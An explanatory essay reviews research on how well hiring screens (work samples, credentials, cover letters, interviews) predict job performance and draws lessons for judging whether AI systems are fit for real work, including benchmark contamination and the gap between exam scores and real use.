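# Telling fluent talk from real competence: what hiring screens offer the evaluation of AI systems

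## What a hiring screen is and how its accuracy is measured

A hiring screen is any procedure an employer uses to choose between applicants before the work starts, such as reading a CV, holding an interview, or setting a written test or a day of trial work. Employers need screens because they can't yet see how well someone will do the job over the coming months and years. Psychologists who study work have spent about a century measuring how well different screens predict job performance. Their results now matter to people who face a similar problem in deciding whether an AI system is fit for a job.

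A food-processing plant that needs a maintenance mechanic might interview an applicant who confidently explains how a gearbox transmits torque, why bearings wear and in what order to take the housing apart. After a week of applicants who mumbled, the manager hires him on the spot. On his first morning, he can't put a dismantled gearbox back together. A firm choosing an AI system can make the same mistake. It asks a language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more of it) how to reorganise a customer database without losing records, and gets an excellent answer. But when the model writes the change and the firm runs it, some customer records are deleted. The manager and the firm both judged an explanation when they needed to know whether the work would be done correctly.

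Selection researchers call the real performance that a screen should predict the *criterion*. For the mechanic, it might be the quality of his repairs over a year. Researchers measure a screen's accuracy with the *validity coefficient*, the correlation between candidates' scores on the screen and on the criterion. A screen with a coefficient of 0 is useless, and one with a coefficient of 1 predicts performance perfectly. An inaccurate screen produces *false passes*, in which the employer accepts a candidate who cannot do the work, and *false rejections*, in which the employer turns away one who can. The plant will soon find out about its false pass, but it will probably never find out that one of the mumblers was an excellent mechanic, because he now works for another employer.

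A poorly chosen criterion can easily make a screen look more accurate than it is. Smith (1991), in *Work Samples as Measures of Performance*, describes a review by Robertson and Kandola that included studies in which one job-like test predicted another, usually longer one. Decision-making exercises predicted performance in a set of simulated management tasks with a median coefficient of .75, which is extraordinarily high for this field. Robertson and Kandola warned that such figures may show only that two similar tests agree. Someone still has to check whether either test is related to the job. An AI evaluator who validates one benchmark against another likewise still has to check whether either is related to the work the system will do.

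### Signs and samples

A *sign* is evidence from which an employer infers competence, such as a degree, a confident manner or a good definition of torque. A *sample* is a piece of the work. In a 1968 passage that Smith quotes, the psychologists Wernimont and Campbell regretted that their field used tests as "signs, or indicators of predispositions to behave in certain ways" and wanted them used as "samples of the characteristic behavior of individuals". They assumed that past performance is the best predictor of future performance. An employer should therefore search an applicant's work history for specific instances of the behaviour the job requires and, if there are none, set a piece of the work or a simulation of it.

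There are several reasons to expect work samples to do better. The employer has less to infer. A real task also draws on several abilities at once, which may interact in ways that adding up separate test scores would miss, and it shows people's working habits. Asher and Sciarrino, who reviewed more than 60 studies in 1974, added a less favorable possibility, that work samples mostly pick out people with experience, who don't necessarily have more aptitude. This matters much more to an employer that plans to train its recruits than to one that needs a mechanic right away.

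Campion tested mechanics this way at a food-processing company in 1972. The mechanics installed pulleys and belts, took apart and repaired a gearbox, aligned a motor and fitted a bushing. They also took written tests, including one of mechanical comprehension. Scores on the hands-on tasks correlated with supervisors' ratings of the mechanics' use of tools, accuracy and overall mechanical ability. None of the written tests showed a statistically significant correlation with any of these ratings.

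A test's resemblance to the job does not guarantee that it will predict performance, though. Inskeep (1971) gave sewing machine operators three tasks modelled closely on shirt-making and compared their times with their piece-rate earnings. The correlations were −.02, −.06 and −.08, so the tasks predicted essentially nothing. Inskeep offered no explanation. Smith suspects that piece-rate earnings were a poor measure of job performance, which is plausible, but someone who already believed in work samples would be inclined to favour that explanation.

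Many screens fall between the two extremes. An interviewer who says "tell me about a time when a machine failed on your shift" is asking the applicant to describe past work. This is closer to a sample than a question about the applicant's strengths would be, but a good talker can still make the work sound better than it was.

### The estimates, old and new

For more than two decades the standard figures came from *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998), which summarised 85 years of research on 19 selection procedures. It treated tests of general mental ability (reasoning tests of the IQ type) as the main screen and judged every other screen by what it added to them. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) re-examined the statistics and concluded that most of the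 coefficients were too high, typically by .10 to .20. A year later the same team set the old and new figures side by side, and six of the rows matter most here. The last column gives the low end of the range across settings, which roughly nine settings in ten should exceed.

| Screen | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (fixed, job-based questions and scoring) | .51 | .42 | .18 |
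| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 | .23 |
| Work-sample test | .54 | .33 | .21 |
| General mental ability test | .51 | .31 | .13 |
| Unstructured interview (free conversation) | .38 | .19 | −.01 |
| Years of experience | .18 | .07 | −.07 |

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, read the new ranking as support for Wernimont and Campbell because the screens at the top are specific to a job, while general measures of ability and personality rank lower. That pattern holds on average. But the estimated validity of work samples, the purest samples in the table, fell more than that of any other screen, and they now rank below an interview and a knowledge test. Anyone who claims simply that samples predict performance better than signs has to explain this result.

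Part of the explanation may be that the rows are not strictly comparable, since the studies behind them covered different jobs and different people. Accuracy also varies widely around the averages. For structured interviews, the middle 80% of settings range from .18 to .66, and Sackett and colleagues suggest thinking of the figure as ".42, plus or minus .24". Work samples vary much less. An employer who cares more about avoiding a bad screen than getting an excellent one could reasonably choose the work sample, because its low end is slightly higher. The spread is probably due partly to employers building some of these screens carefully and others in a hurry.

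### Why the old figures were too high

Newer studies changed the estimates in some rows, but the larger cause was a correction for range restriction. Suppose the plant gives 200 applicants a test of mechanical knowledge and hires the 20 who score highest. A year later it wants to know whether the test works, but it has performance records for only those 20, whose test scores are nearly alike. It can learn little from such similar scores about who repairs gearboxes well, even if the test would have separated good mechanics from bad ones among all 200. The correlation between test scores and performance among the people hired therefore understates the correlation among all applicants, which is the one the plant wants to know.

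Researchers can correct for this if they know how much the band has narrowed. Let *r* be the correlation among the people hired, and *u* the standard deviation of their scores divided by the standard deviation among all applicants. In the simplest case, where the employer hired on the test score itself:

corrected *r* = (*r*/*u*) ÷ √(1 + *r*²(1/*u*² − 1))

An observed correlation of .25 becomes .36 if *u* is .67, but only .29 if *u* is .86. The corrected value therefore depends heavily on *u*, which most studies do not report. Researchers who pool studies have usually taken the average *u* from the few studies that report it and applied it to all of them.

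Sackett and colleagues saw that those few were unrepresentative. Calculating *u* requires data on applicants, so a study must test people at the point of hiring and follow them up. About 80% of the studies in these reviews tested current employees, whom the employer had hired on some other basis. Hiring could have narrowed the range of their test scores only indirectly, through the test's correlation with whatever the employer did use. That effect is small unless the correlation exceeds about .70 and the employer hired a tenth of applicants or fewer. Applying the large correction to these studies therefore inflated the result. Where Sackett and colleagues had no sound basis for estimating *u*, they made no correction, accepting that some of their figures would be slightly low.

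The most disputed number is the one for mental ability. The old figure of .51 was based on studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery, a test that US employment offices used, for which John Hunter estimated *u* at .67 in 1983. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, used a later re-analysis of the same reports and estimated *u* at .86. They found almost no restriction in a newer set of studies of the same test, which covered about 38,000 people.

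Two critics, Ones and Viswesvaran, still argued that ability tests show similar raw correlations in studies of applicants and of employees, so the range restriction must be similar too. Schmitt, Gooding and colleagues (1984) provide evidence against this. They separated studies by whether the employer had used the test to hire. For ability tests, the raw correlation was .34 among current employees, .30 among new hires whose scores the employer had ignored, and .26 where the employer had used the scores. We would expect this pattern if using a test to hire is what narrows the range of scores. Sackett's side seems to have the better argument here, though the critics are right that some studies of employees must involve real restriction, and nobody knows exactly how many.

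Later estimates have mostly been even lower. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), co-authored by Sackett, puts the coefficient for ability tests at .22 in studies from this century. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, analysed 649 coefficients from four periods and found that the share of differences in performance explained by ability scores had fallen, at the extremes, from 42.3% to 2.6%, or from a correlation of about .65 to .16. They attribute the drop to education, because when employers demand degrees, applicants for a given job are already similar in ability, which leaves a test smaller differences to detect. Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025), in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*, still argue for using ability tests in hiring and admissions.

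### Methods, traits and the quality of the yardstick

Hough and Oswald (2023), in *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence*, offer a different reply, which does not dispute the statistics. They point out that an interview is a method, while mental ability is a trait. An interviewer can ask about technical knowledge, getting on with colleagues or nothing in particular, so ranking "structured interview" above "mental ability" compares a way of asking with a thing one might ask about. In their view, validity comes from the match between what a screen measures and what the criterion measures. Structured interviews do well largely because their designers start from an analysis of the job.

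Their best example comes from medical schools. Tests that presented students with awkward interpersonal situations predicted performance in schools oriented towards patient care, but not in schools oriented towards basic science, where the work was different. Sackett and colleagues accept the point, which makes the table less useful for choosing a screen than it looks. A structured interview is only a format, so an employer who buys one because the table lists a validity of .42 can't assume it will predict performance that well in the job being filled.

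The criterion in most of this research is a supervisor's rating of overall performance, which has its own problems. Cucina and Hayes, who defend ability tests, object that such ratings may leave out much of what matters, and note that mental ability predicts handgun marksmanship better than it predicts supervisors' ratings. Sackett and colleagues grant that ratings may be deficient, but reply that much or most of what is known about selection rests on them.

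Ratings are noisy too, and researchers correct for that by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability (a reliability of 1 would mean no noise). For assessment centres, the simulated tasks that employers mostly use to select managers, Sackett and colleagues first assumed a reliability of .60. A new study then put the figure for managers' ratings at .46, and that change alone raised the estimated validity of the centres from .29 to .33.

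An AI evaluator may be better placed here, because the firm with the customer database can count the missing records rather than ask a supervisor for an impression.

### What a coefficient buys

Correlations are hard to feel. Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, extended to correlations a way of restating statistical results as probabilities. If scores on the screen and on the job both follow a normal distribution, and do so jointly, then the share of candidates in the top half on both is 1/4 + arcsin(*r*)/2π. Half of all candidates are in the top half on the screen, so dividing by one half gives the chance that someone who did well on the screen also does well on the job:

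1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

A screen's correlation with job performance can be converted into the chance that, of two candidates taken at random, the one with the higher score is the better worker. A coin toss would pick the better worker 50% of the time, compared with about 56% for the unstructured interview (correlation .19), 61% for the work sample (.33) and 64% for the structured interview (.42).

Suppose a hundred people apply, half of them would be above-average workers, and the employer hires fifty. Choosing at random would produce 25 false passes. On these figures, an unstructured interview would reduce that to 22, a work sample to about 20, and a structured interview to 18. Because the employer hires as many people as there are good workers, each false pass also means a good candidate is rejected, so false rejections fall by the same amount.

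That is modest accuracy for so much interviewing. Highhouse and Brooks (2023), in *Interpreting the magnitude of predictor effect sizes*, think screens disappoint because people measure them against perfect prediction. No screen could reach that standard, since illness, a bad manager or luck will affect how a hire turns out. They would compare a screen with hiring at random and with the best prediction anyone has achieved. Based on nearly 8,000 published correlations between attitudes and behaviour, they count a correlation above about .29 as large.

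Employers can also gain more from a screen of the same validity by hiring a smaller share of applicants. If they take only the top tenth on the screen, the people they hire will average about 1.75 × *r* standard deviations above the typical applicant, which is .74 at a validity of .42 and .33 at .19. Few employers rely on one screen. Across all combinations of five common ones, Sackett and colleagues calculate an average validity of .47, against .51 using the old figures, so the estimate fell much less for a whole selection system than for its parts. Even so, structured interviews still pass some weak candidates, as the 18 false passes show.

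### Three questions for carrying a screen over to AI

All the coefficients above describe people. Whether a design still works when the candidate is an AI system depends on three questions.

A hiring screen can sample the work itself or infer competence from a sign. A sample needs the fewest assumptions about who is taking it. If the task is to reorganise a database, the evaluator can check whether the records survived, regardless of whether a person or a model wrote the code. The evaluator still has to show that the test tasks resemble the tasks in use, and, as Inskeep's sewing machines illustrate, a close surface resemblance may not be enough. With a sign, someone also has to justify the inference from the evidence to competence for the new kind of candidate.

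**Does the inference rest on a correlation found only among people?** This question is hardest to answer for job knowledge tests. Hunter and Hunter, in a 1984 analysis that Smith reports, found that scores on such tests correlated .78 with performance on work samples. An employer might therefore ask a mechanic how to repair a gearbox instead of watching the mechanic repair one. But people mostly acquire job knowledge along with practice, in training or on the job, while a language model can acquire it from text without having repaired anything. We can't tell from the figure for people whether the correlation holds for models. Such correlations can change even among people, if Steel and Fariborzi are right that a few decades of wider education removed most of the link between ability scores and performance.

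A validity coefficient is also hard to apply in practice to AI systems, because it describes differences across many candidates and an evaluator may have only five systems to choose from, several of them trained in similar ways on similar text. If the developers also released each one only after it scored well on a popular benchmark, the scores will bunch together, and this range restriction will make the benchmark seem to predict very little among the models on sale.

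**Could the candidate have trained on the screen?** Sackett and colleagues consider it an advantage of work samples and knowledge tests that applicants can do better through study and practice. That holds for people who prepare honestly, since someone who practises on gearboxes to pass a gearbox test learns to repair gearboxes. Memorising the answers doesn't teach that skill, and an AI developer can do the equivalent on a scale no applicant could match, or do it by accident if the test questions are in the model's training text. The research on people offers limited guidance here, because a developer whose sales depend on a benchmark score has every reason to prepare, while some four-fifths of the studies tested current employees, who had much less reason than applicants to prepare or to fake their answers.

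## Reading credentials, applications and exam scores

Employers first see most applicants on paper, through a degree, a certificate, a list of past jobs and perhaps a letter. These take only a minute or two to read, so an employer can read everyone's. Almost all of them are signs of competence, and a sign is useful only if good candidates have it more often than bad ones. Bad candidates want it too, so something has to stop them from getting it.

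Economists usually answer that cost stops less able applicants from getting the same credentials as able ones. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) compares hiring to buying a lottery ticket, because the employer commits its money before it learns what the person can do. The paper uses *signals* for attributes that applicants can change, such as education, and *indices* for those they can't, such as age. Applicants will acquire a signal whenever it raises their pay by more than it costs them, counting time and misery as well as fees. A signal therefore separates able applicants from less able ones only if it costs the less able more.

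### Why a credential must cost the less able more

Suppose the food-processing plant hires mechanics on one-year contracts. An able mechanic is worth $60,000 to the plant and a less able one $40,000. Both kinds are equally common, and the plant can't tell them apart when hiring. It decides to pay $60,000 to anyone with a certain certificate and $40,000 to everyone else. An able mechanic learns the material quickly, so the certificate course costs him $12,000 in fees and lost evenings. A less able one has to repeat half the modules, so it costs him $30,000.

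| | Able mechanic | Less able mechanic |
|---|---|---|
| Worth to the plant | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Cost of the certificate | $12,000 | $30,000 |
| Pay minus cost, with certificate | $48,000 | $30,000 |
| Pay without certificate | $40,000 | $40,000 |

Only the able mechanics enrol. At the end of the year the plant finds that its certified mechanics were worth $60,000, so it carries on as before. Spence calls an employer's beliefs self-confirming when they produce the evidence that supports them. This can happen even if the course teaches nothing about gearboxes. Even the able mechanics may not gain from certification. They keep $48,000, but the plant would have paid everyone the average of $50,000 if certificates didn't exist.

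The certificate works as long as the $20,000 pay gap is larger than the able mechanic's cost and smaller than the less able one's. In Spence's own example, less able workers are worth 1 to an employer and able workers are worth 2. Education of level *y* costs a less able worker *y* and an able worker *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with education of at least *k*, and 1 to everyone else. The less able stay away if 2 − *k* < 1, and the able enrol if 2 − *k*/2 > 1, so any requirement between 1 and 2 separates them. An employer could demand almost twice as much education as it needs and never discover this from the people it hired.

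Now suppose a website starts to offer the same certificate for $5,000 and a weekend's work, and both kinds of mechanic find it equally easy. Everyone enrols. The plant soon notices that certified mechanics are worth only $50,000 on average and cuts their pay to match. If it still assumes that anyone without the certificate is worth $40,000, mechanics will keep buying it to avoid the lower rate. Every applicant then has the certificate, so the plant can't use it to tell the two kinds of mechanic apart.

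Spence added that the cost of a signal may be correlated with ability in one job but not in another. An employer might be able to use a technical writing course to distinguish good authors of repair manuals from bad ones, but learn little from it about who can repair a gearbox.

### What experience, grades and certificates predict

Years of experience are a poor predictor of how workers will do in a new job. *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience* (Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues, 2019) pooled 81 samples of workers and found that experience gained before joining an employer correlated .06 with performance in the new job, .11 with performance in training and .00 with leaving. With a correlation of .06, the more experienced of two randomly chosen workers is the better one about 52% of the time. Counting only experience in relevant tasks, jobs or occupations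 raised the correlation with job performance to just .07. Experience predicted somewhat better when people had just started the job, though few studies had looked at that.

Spence's argument suggests a reason. A bad mechanic gains experience as fast as a good one, provided someone keeps employing him. The studies may also understate the value of experience, because they cover only people who got the job. An employer that hires a novice has probably seen something else it liked, which would narrow the performance gap between novices and veterans in the data. Van Iddekinge himself puts much of the blame on how experience is measured. In a university news release, *Work experience poor predictor of future job performance* (2019), he advised employers to find better ways of measuring experience rather than ignore it.

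Similarly, years of education predict job performance less well than grades do. Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 summary put the validity of years of education at .10. *Making the grade?*, by Van Iddekinge, Arnold and Krivacek, reports a correlation of .21 between academic performance and job performance. The correlation is in the .30s and .40s for courses close to the future job, including practical classes in which teachers assess students on behaviour the job requires. A grade from such a class is close to a work sample, except that someone other than the employer set and marked the task.

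Certificates are harder to judge because researchers have studied them much less than their importance would suggest. Job knowledge tests in general are among the better predictors, but *What Do We Know About Job Knowledge Tests?* (2025) points out that the evidence for them had rested mainly on one very brief review from more than 30 years ago, and describes its own results as some of the first pooled evidence on professional certification exams. Employers usually see only that an applicant passed, not the exam score, so someone who barely passed looks the same as someone who came top. A certificate that the law requires of every applicant may have kept out some dangerous people, but it can't help an employer choose among those who remain.

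### How cover letters lost their value

The plant's weekend certificate is invented, but something similar happened to job applications on Freelancer.com. Employers there post small, mostly digital jobs, and workers from around the world bid with a price and a short written proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 2.7 million applications for some 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, from well before ChatGPT's release to well after it.

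Galdin and Silbert used a language model to measure how closely each proposal addressed the job it was for. The model scored each proposal 0, 1 or 2 on each of nine criteria. Five covered tailoring, such as whether the worker had read the details of the post and understood how complex the task was. The other four covered general quality, such as clear English and relevant experience. Galdin and Silbert gave the tailoring criteria double weight and scaled the total to run from 0 to 18. If a proposal was almost a copy of another by the same worker, they set its tailoring scores to zero.

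Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, employers favored tailored proposals. Scoring one standard deviation higher on tailoring raised a worker's chance of getting the job as much as cutting the bid by $25.67, in a market where the average bid was about $149. Tailoring scores predicted employers' choices, while scores for general writing quality had no clear effect.

Employers had good reason to care about tailoring. Workers took about a minute and a half on average to read a post and write a proposal, and when the same worker took longer, the proposal was usually more tailored. Workers who wrote tailored proposals and got the job were also more likely to finish it with a five-star rating. About 41% of that link disappeared once Galdin and Silbert accounted for the time spent. An employer could tell from a good proposal that the worker had made the effort to read the post, and workers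 who did so tended to put effort into the job too.

In April 2023 Freelancer.com gave paying members a tool that wrote proposals for them. By spring 2024, proposals written with the tool scored 11.88 on average for tailoring, against 5.16 for proposals before ChatGPT. The amount employers would pay for one standard deviation of tailoring had fallen to $14.85, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker would finish the job with five stars. Time spent on the proposal still did, but employers can't see it, and among proposals written with the tool, those that had taken longer scored lower. Scores varied more than before, but employers could no longer learn much about the workers from the differences.

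Galdin and Silbert built a mathematical model of the site, in which more able workers need less effort to write a good proposal, and fitted it to data from before ChatGPT. They then removed written proposals from the model, so that employers had to choose on price, reputation and a few other visible facts. In this simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Part of the reason is that more able workers tended to have higher costs, perhaps because they had better offers elsewhere, and so lost out when everyone competed on price.

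Nobody observed those changes in hiring on the real site. The simulation also assumes that proposals have become worthless, while real employers in 2024 still paid $14.85 for something in them. Proposals may have kept some value, or employers may have been slow to give up an old habit. Since tailoring had stopped predicting how jobs turned out, habit seems at least as likely.

### Did AI-written letters win interviews?

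*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the same website and button over eight months of 2023, in two other categories of work, web programming in PHP and internet marketing. It measured tailoring by the number of distinctive words a letter shared with the job post. Only members on certain plans had the button, so the study could compare how results changed for workers with and without access. Access raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations on average, and using the button raised it by 1.31. Workers who had previously written generic letters gained the most.

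The effect on callbacks, meaning private messages from an employer to an applicant, is much less certain. Assuming that the two groups of workers would have followed parallel paths without the tool, access to it raised the chance of a callback by 0.38 percentage points from a base of 7.37%, a relative gain of 5.2%. When Cui and colleagues allowed for plausible departures from that assumption, the gain was no longer distinguishable from zero. In the abstract of their September 2025 version, they said that the tool raised callbacks. In the November 2026 revision, they call the evidence only suggestive, which is the safer reading.

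The evidence about employers as a group is stronger. After the tool arrived, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52%. It weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it, so workers who still wrote their own letters got less credit for tailoring them. Employers who had hired on the site before discounted tailoring by about half, and newcomers by about a quarter. Most employers on the site hire once or twice, so few could have learned this from repeated disappointments. They may instead have noticed that applications as a whole looked suspiciously good.

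Employers turned to reputation instead. The link between callbacks and the site's reputation score, which summarises past jobs and reviews, grew by 22%. This was probably sensible, since Galdin and Silbert found that reputation predicted five-star completion both before and after ChatGPT. But the shift is hard on newcomers, who have no reviews and can no longer make up for that with a careful letter. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, completed jobs or wages in the first months. This doesn't contradict the simulation, which was mainly about which workers get the jobs, but it doesn't support predictions that the market would collapse.

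A field experiment in the Netherlands tested more directly whether AI help gets people interviews. For *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues recruited 137 job-seeking students who were about to graduate. Each chose one of four large companies and had about an hour to write it a cover letter. Some could use ChatGPT 3.5 and the rest could not, although 18% of them tried. Two recruiters from the chosen company then graded each application without knowing who had had help.

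The letters written with ChatGPT scored 0.22 standard deviations higher, mostly for their introductions and closing paragraphs. They contained over a third fewer language errors, but used longer words and were harder to read. ChatGPT didn't detectably improve what recruiters cared about most, which was clarity and the explanation of why the applicant wanted the job, or raise their stated likelihood of offering an interview.

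The experiment was too small to establish the apparent disagreement with Freelancer.com. In the group without ChatGPT, about 28% of the recruiters' ratings meant a high chance of an interview. Judging by the standard errors, the figure with ChatGPT could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 48%. A relative gain of 5.2% would move 28% to about 29%, a change too small to detect with 137 students. The two markets also differ in what employers look for. A coding client wants to know that the worker has understood the task, which a model can work out from the job post. A graduate recruiter wants to know why this student wants this job, and ChatGPT 3.5 had little information about that. A later model given more information about the applicant might well supply a convincing reason, and that part of the letter would then lose its value to recruiters too.

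The studies agree more on what letters reveal than on whom they help. In the Dutch experiment, weaker letters improved most, which narrowed the gap between weak and strong ones. The version accepted for publication, *Labor market signals* (2026), concludes that AI makes letters less informative. Abbas Nejad and colleagues also showed a selection of the letters to another 401 recruiters and told some of them which applicants had used AI. Those who were told thought more highly of a strong letter if the applicant had written it alone. Without being told, recruiters could guess no better than chance which letters had AI help.

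ChatGPT also graded the letters, without information about which ones it had helped with, and it gave the ones it had helped with higher marks than the recruiters did. This matters to anyone who uses one language model to grade another's work. A language model also produced Galdin and Silbert's scores, so some of the jump from 5.16 to 11.88 may reflect bias in the grader. Galdin and Silbert did check the model against human readers on a small sample. More reassuringly, Cui and colleagues used word counts instead and still found that tailoring rose and lost much of its value.

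In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests that employers use live tests, or hire someone for the first tenth of a job before committing to the rest. Both would replace the letter with a sample of the work.

### An exam pass as an AI system's credential

A firm choosing an AI system also starts with written evidence. Developers publish their models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard tasks marked in an agreed way, and on professional exams in fields such as law and medicine. The sales pitch that comes with the scores is like a cover letter, and a language model may well have written it. The firm should give its polish no weight, because a developer can produce a polished pitch as easily for a poor system as for a good one.

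Scores deserve more credit than that, since a model can't get a high one without producing right answers. But under Spence's condition, an exam pass separates good systems from bad ones only if systems that would do the job badly find the exam harder to pass. This is usually true of people. Someone who will never make a competent doctor tends to struggle with the medical syllabus too, and has to give up years to find out. A language model is trained on the syllabus along with much of everything else people have written, and this may cost its developer about the same whether or not the model can handle a consultation. Training aimed at the exam, or leaked questions, would make a high score even easier to get.

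The exam was also never meant to be the only check on a doctor. In the United States, a doctor who has passed the written licensing exams has spent years in medical school and examined patients while a qualified doctor watched, and must complete at least a year of supervised hospital work before practising independently. The examiners can leave a lot out of the written papers because other people have already seen the candidate do it, or soon will. They don't need to test, for example, whether the candidate will notice that a frightened patient has left out the most important symptom. A model that passes the same papers has shown that it can do the part the examiners chose to test, but nobody has supervised it doing the rest.

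Whoever writes an exam question also does some of the doctor's work by picking out the relevant symptoms, putting them into medical language and often listing the possible answers. A person who asks a chatbot about a bad headache has none of that help, and may not know to mention a stiff neck.

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,298 people were each given one of ten medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what the person in the scenario should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants could consult one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the others could use any source they liked. Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who consulted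 the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the participants who could use any source.

The models had the knowledge, but much of it got lost in the conversation. Participants often left out details that the model needed, and sometimes they didn't take up the right condition when a model suggested it. Bean and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with simulated patients, played by a language model, but the simulations didn't predict the trouble that real people had. That is discouraging for developers, who would much prefer simulated users because they cost less. The real participants were working from a script and weren't ill, so they may have been less persistent than worried patients, but a gap of 60 percentage points is too large to explain that way.

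All three models date from 2024, and developers have since released far stronger ones. A newer model might ask about the stiff neck before the user mentions it, which would remove one cause of the failure. But better exam scores can't show whether this has happened. The models in the study already named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when working alone, so even a perfect successor could gain only about five points on that measure, while the people using it had more than 60 points to gain. Finding out requires testing the new model with real users again. Strong scores can also mislead about current systems outside medicine. The research group Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that two leading models with nearly equal scores on its benchmark index differed by 17 points on its own staff's work.

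An evaluator can still use exam scores as a minimum requirement. If a model gets basic questions about drug interactions wrong when given all the facts, there is little reason to expect it to do better when a patient supplies only half of them, so rejecting it will rarely be a mistake. Accepting a model because it passed is much riskier. So is choosing a model that scored 94% over one that scored 91%, because the exam leaves out a large part of the job, and a small difference in scores is very weak evidence of how the models would do on that part.

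The evaluator should also check which version of the AI system took the exam. The nurse who turns up for a shift is the person who earned the licence, but a developer can change the model behind a product without changing the product's name. The advertised score may also come from a version with more computing time, different instructions or tools that the customer won't have.

AI vendors also cite experience, for example by claiming that 500 companies already use their system. Like a mechanic's years on the job, this shows that customers have kept paying, but they might do so because the system works or because replacing it would be a nuisance. The firm with the customer database would learn more by asking how many databases of similar size the system has reorganised and how many records it lost.

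## Interviewing: from free conversation to fixed questions and scoring

Nearly every employer wants to talk to applicants before hiring them. Unstructured interviews predict performance poorly, yet interviewers trust the impressions they form in them, and one set of experiments partly explains why.

### Interviews with random answers

In *Belief in the unstructured interview*, Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) asked 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University to interview a fellow student for 20 minutes and then predict that student's grade average for a particular semester. The interviewers knew the student's age, major and courses. Before predicting, they also saw the student's earlier grade average and learned that it was the best statistical predictor of grades at the university. Most then used the same kinds of background facts to predict the grades of a second student they hadn't met.

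A third of the interviewers could ask anything they liked. The others could ask only questions with two possible answers, such as yes or no. With about half of these restricted interviewers, the interviewee secretly began to answer at random after a break halfway through, using the first letters of the last two words of each question. If both letters fell in the same half of the alphabet, the interviewee said yes, and otherwise no. "Do you study every day?" would get a yes, because *e* and *d* are both in the first half, and "Do you study at weekends?" would get a no. An interviewer might notice that these answers conflict, but could just as easily conclude that the student works hard all week and rests at weekends.

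Some interviewees worried that the trick would become obvious, but it never did. Interviewers who got random answers rated their agreement that the interview gave them valuable information at 3.31 on a four-point scale, compared with 3.00 for truthful yes-or-no answers and 3.12 for free conversation. These differences could easily be chance. But if the interviewers had been learning much from what students told them, the truthful answers should have seemed clearly more valuable.

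The interviews also made predictions worse. The correlation between predicted and actual grades was .31 for students the interviewers had met and .61 for students they hadn't. Using the earlier grade average as the prediction would have achieved .65. Dana and colleagues attribute this to *dilution*, in which people rely less on good information when they also have a lot of irrelevant information. For example, an interviewer who has just heard about a student's new planner and early mornings gives less weight to the student's earlier grades.

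Interviewers can also explain away almost anything, which Dana and colleagues call *sensemaking*. They describe a job applicant who so impressed a panel that it hired her on the spot. One interviewer particularly admired how composed the applicant was after arriving 25 minutes late. Nobody on the panel had asked her about it, but she had been given the wrong time and thought she was five minutes early.

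The evidence that interviews do harm is weaker than the evidence that interviewers can't tell how much they have learned from them. The first experiment involved only five interviewees and seven semester averages. In a second, 64 students watched recorded interviews instead of holding them, and their predictions were about as accurate with an interview (.28) as without one (.26). Few employers have a predictor as good as earlier grades are for later grades, so they have less to lose from diluting it with an interview. Dana and colleagues then told the viewers that half the recordings contained random answers, this time from start to finish. Of the 32 who had watched a random interview, 19 still thought it was genuine. In a third experiment, 57% of 169 students said they would rather have a random interview than none when predicting grades.

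In 1979 the Texas legislature unintentionally set up a similar test when it made a medical school in Houston admit 50 more applicants. The school had already rejected them, largely because of unstructured interviews. By the end of their training and a year of practice, these students had done as well as those the school had chosen first.

### Does self-promotion predict anything?

Applicants also try to influence the impression they make, which psychologists call *impression management*. This includes honest efforts, such as describing a real achievement well, as well as flattery and fabrication.

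The best-known figures come from a 2009 meta-analysis by Barrick, Shaffer and DeGrassi. It found that impression management correlated .47 with interview ratings but only .15 with job performance ratings, according to Peck and Levashina's *Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings* (2017). That would mean interviewers reward it far more than supervisors do. But when Peck and Levashina pooled 18 articles themselves, some older than the 2009 study and some newer, the two correlations were almost equal, at .22 and .24. Two of the ten samples behind the .24 supplied most of the participants, and the other eight gave .16. The gap is probably smaller than the 2009 figures suggest, but how much smaller is unknown.

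These comparisons also don't follow the same people from the interview to the job. The correlations with job performance are for impression management at work, where employees may be flattering the supervisor who rates them. A study of whether applicants who sell themselves well in interviews become better workers would have to observe their interviews and later ask their supervisors how they perform.

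Ingold, Kleinmann and colleagues, in *Shall we Continue or Stop Disapproving of Self-Presentation?*, studied 92 employed people in Switzerland who were practising for their next job application. Trained observers scored each person's impression management from a video of a simulated interview. People who used more impression management got higher interview ratings (correlation .20), but their supervisors at work rated them no better or worse than the others (correlation .01). When participants reported their own impression management, it correlated .35 with interview ratings and .15 with supervisors' ratings, though the .15 could be due to chance in a group this small.

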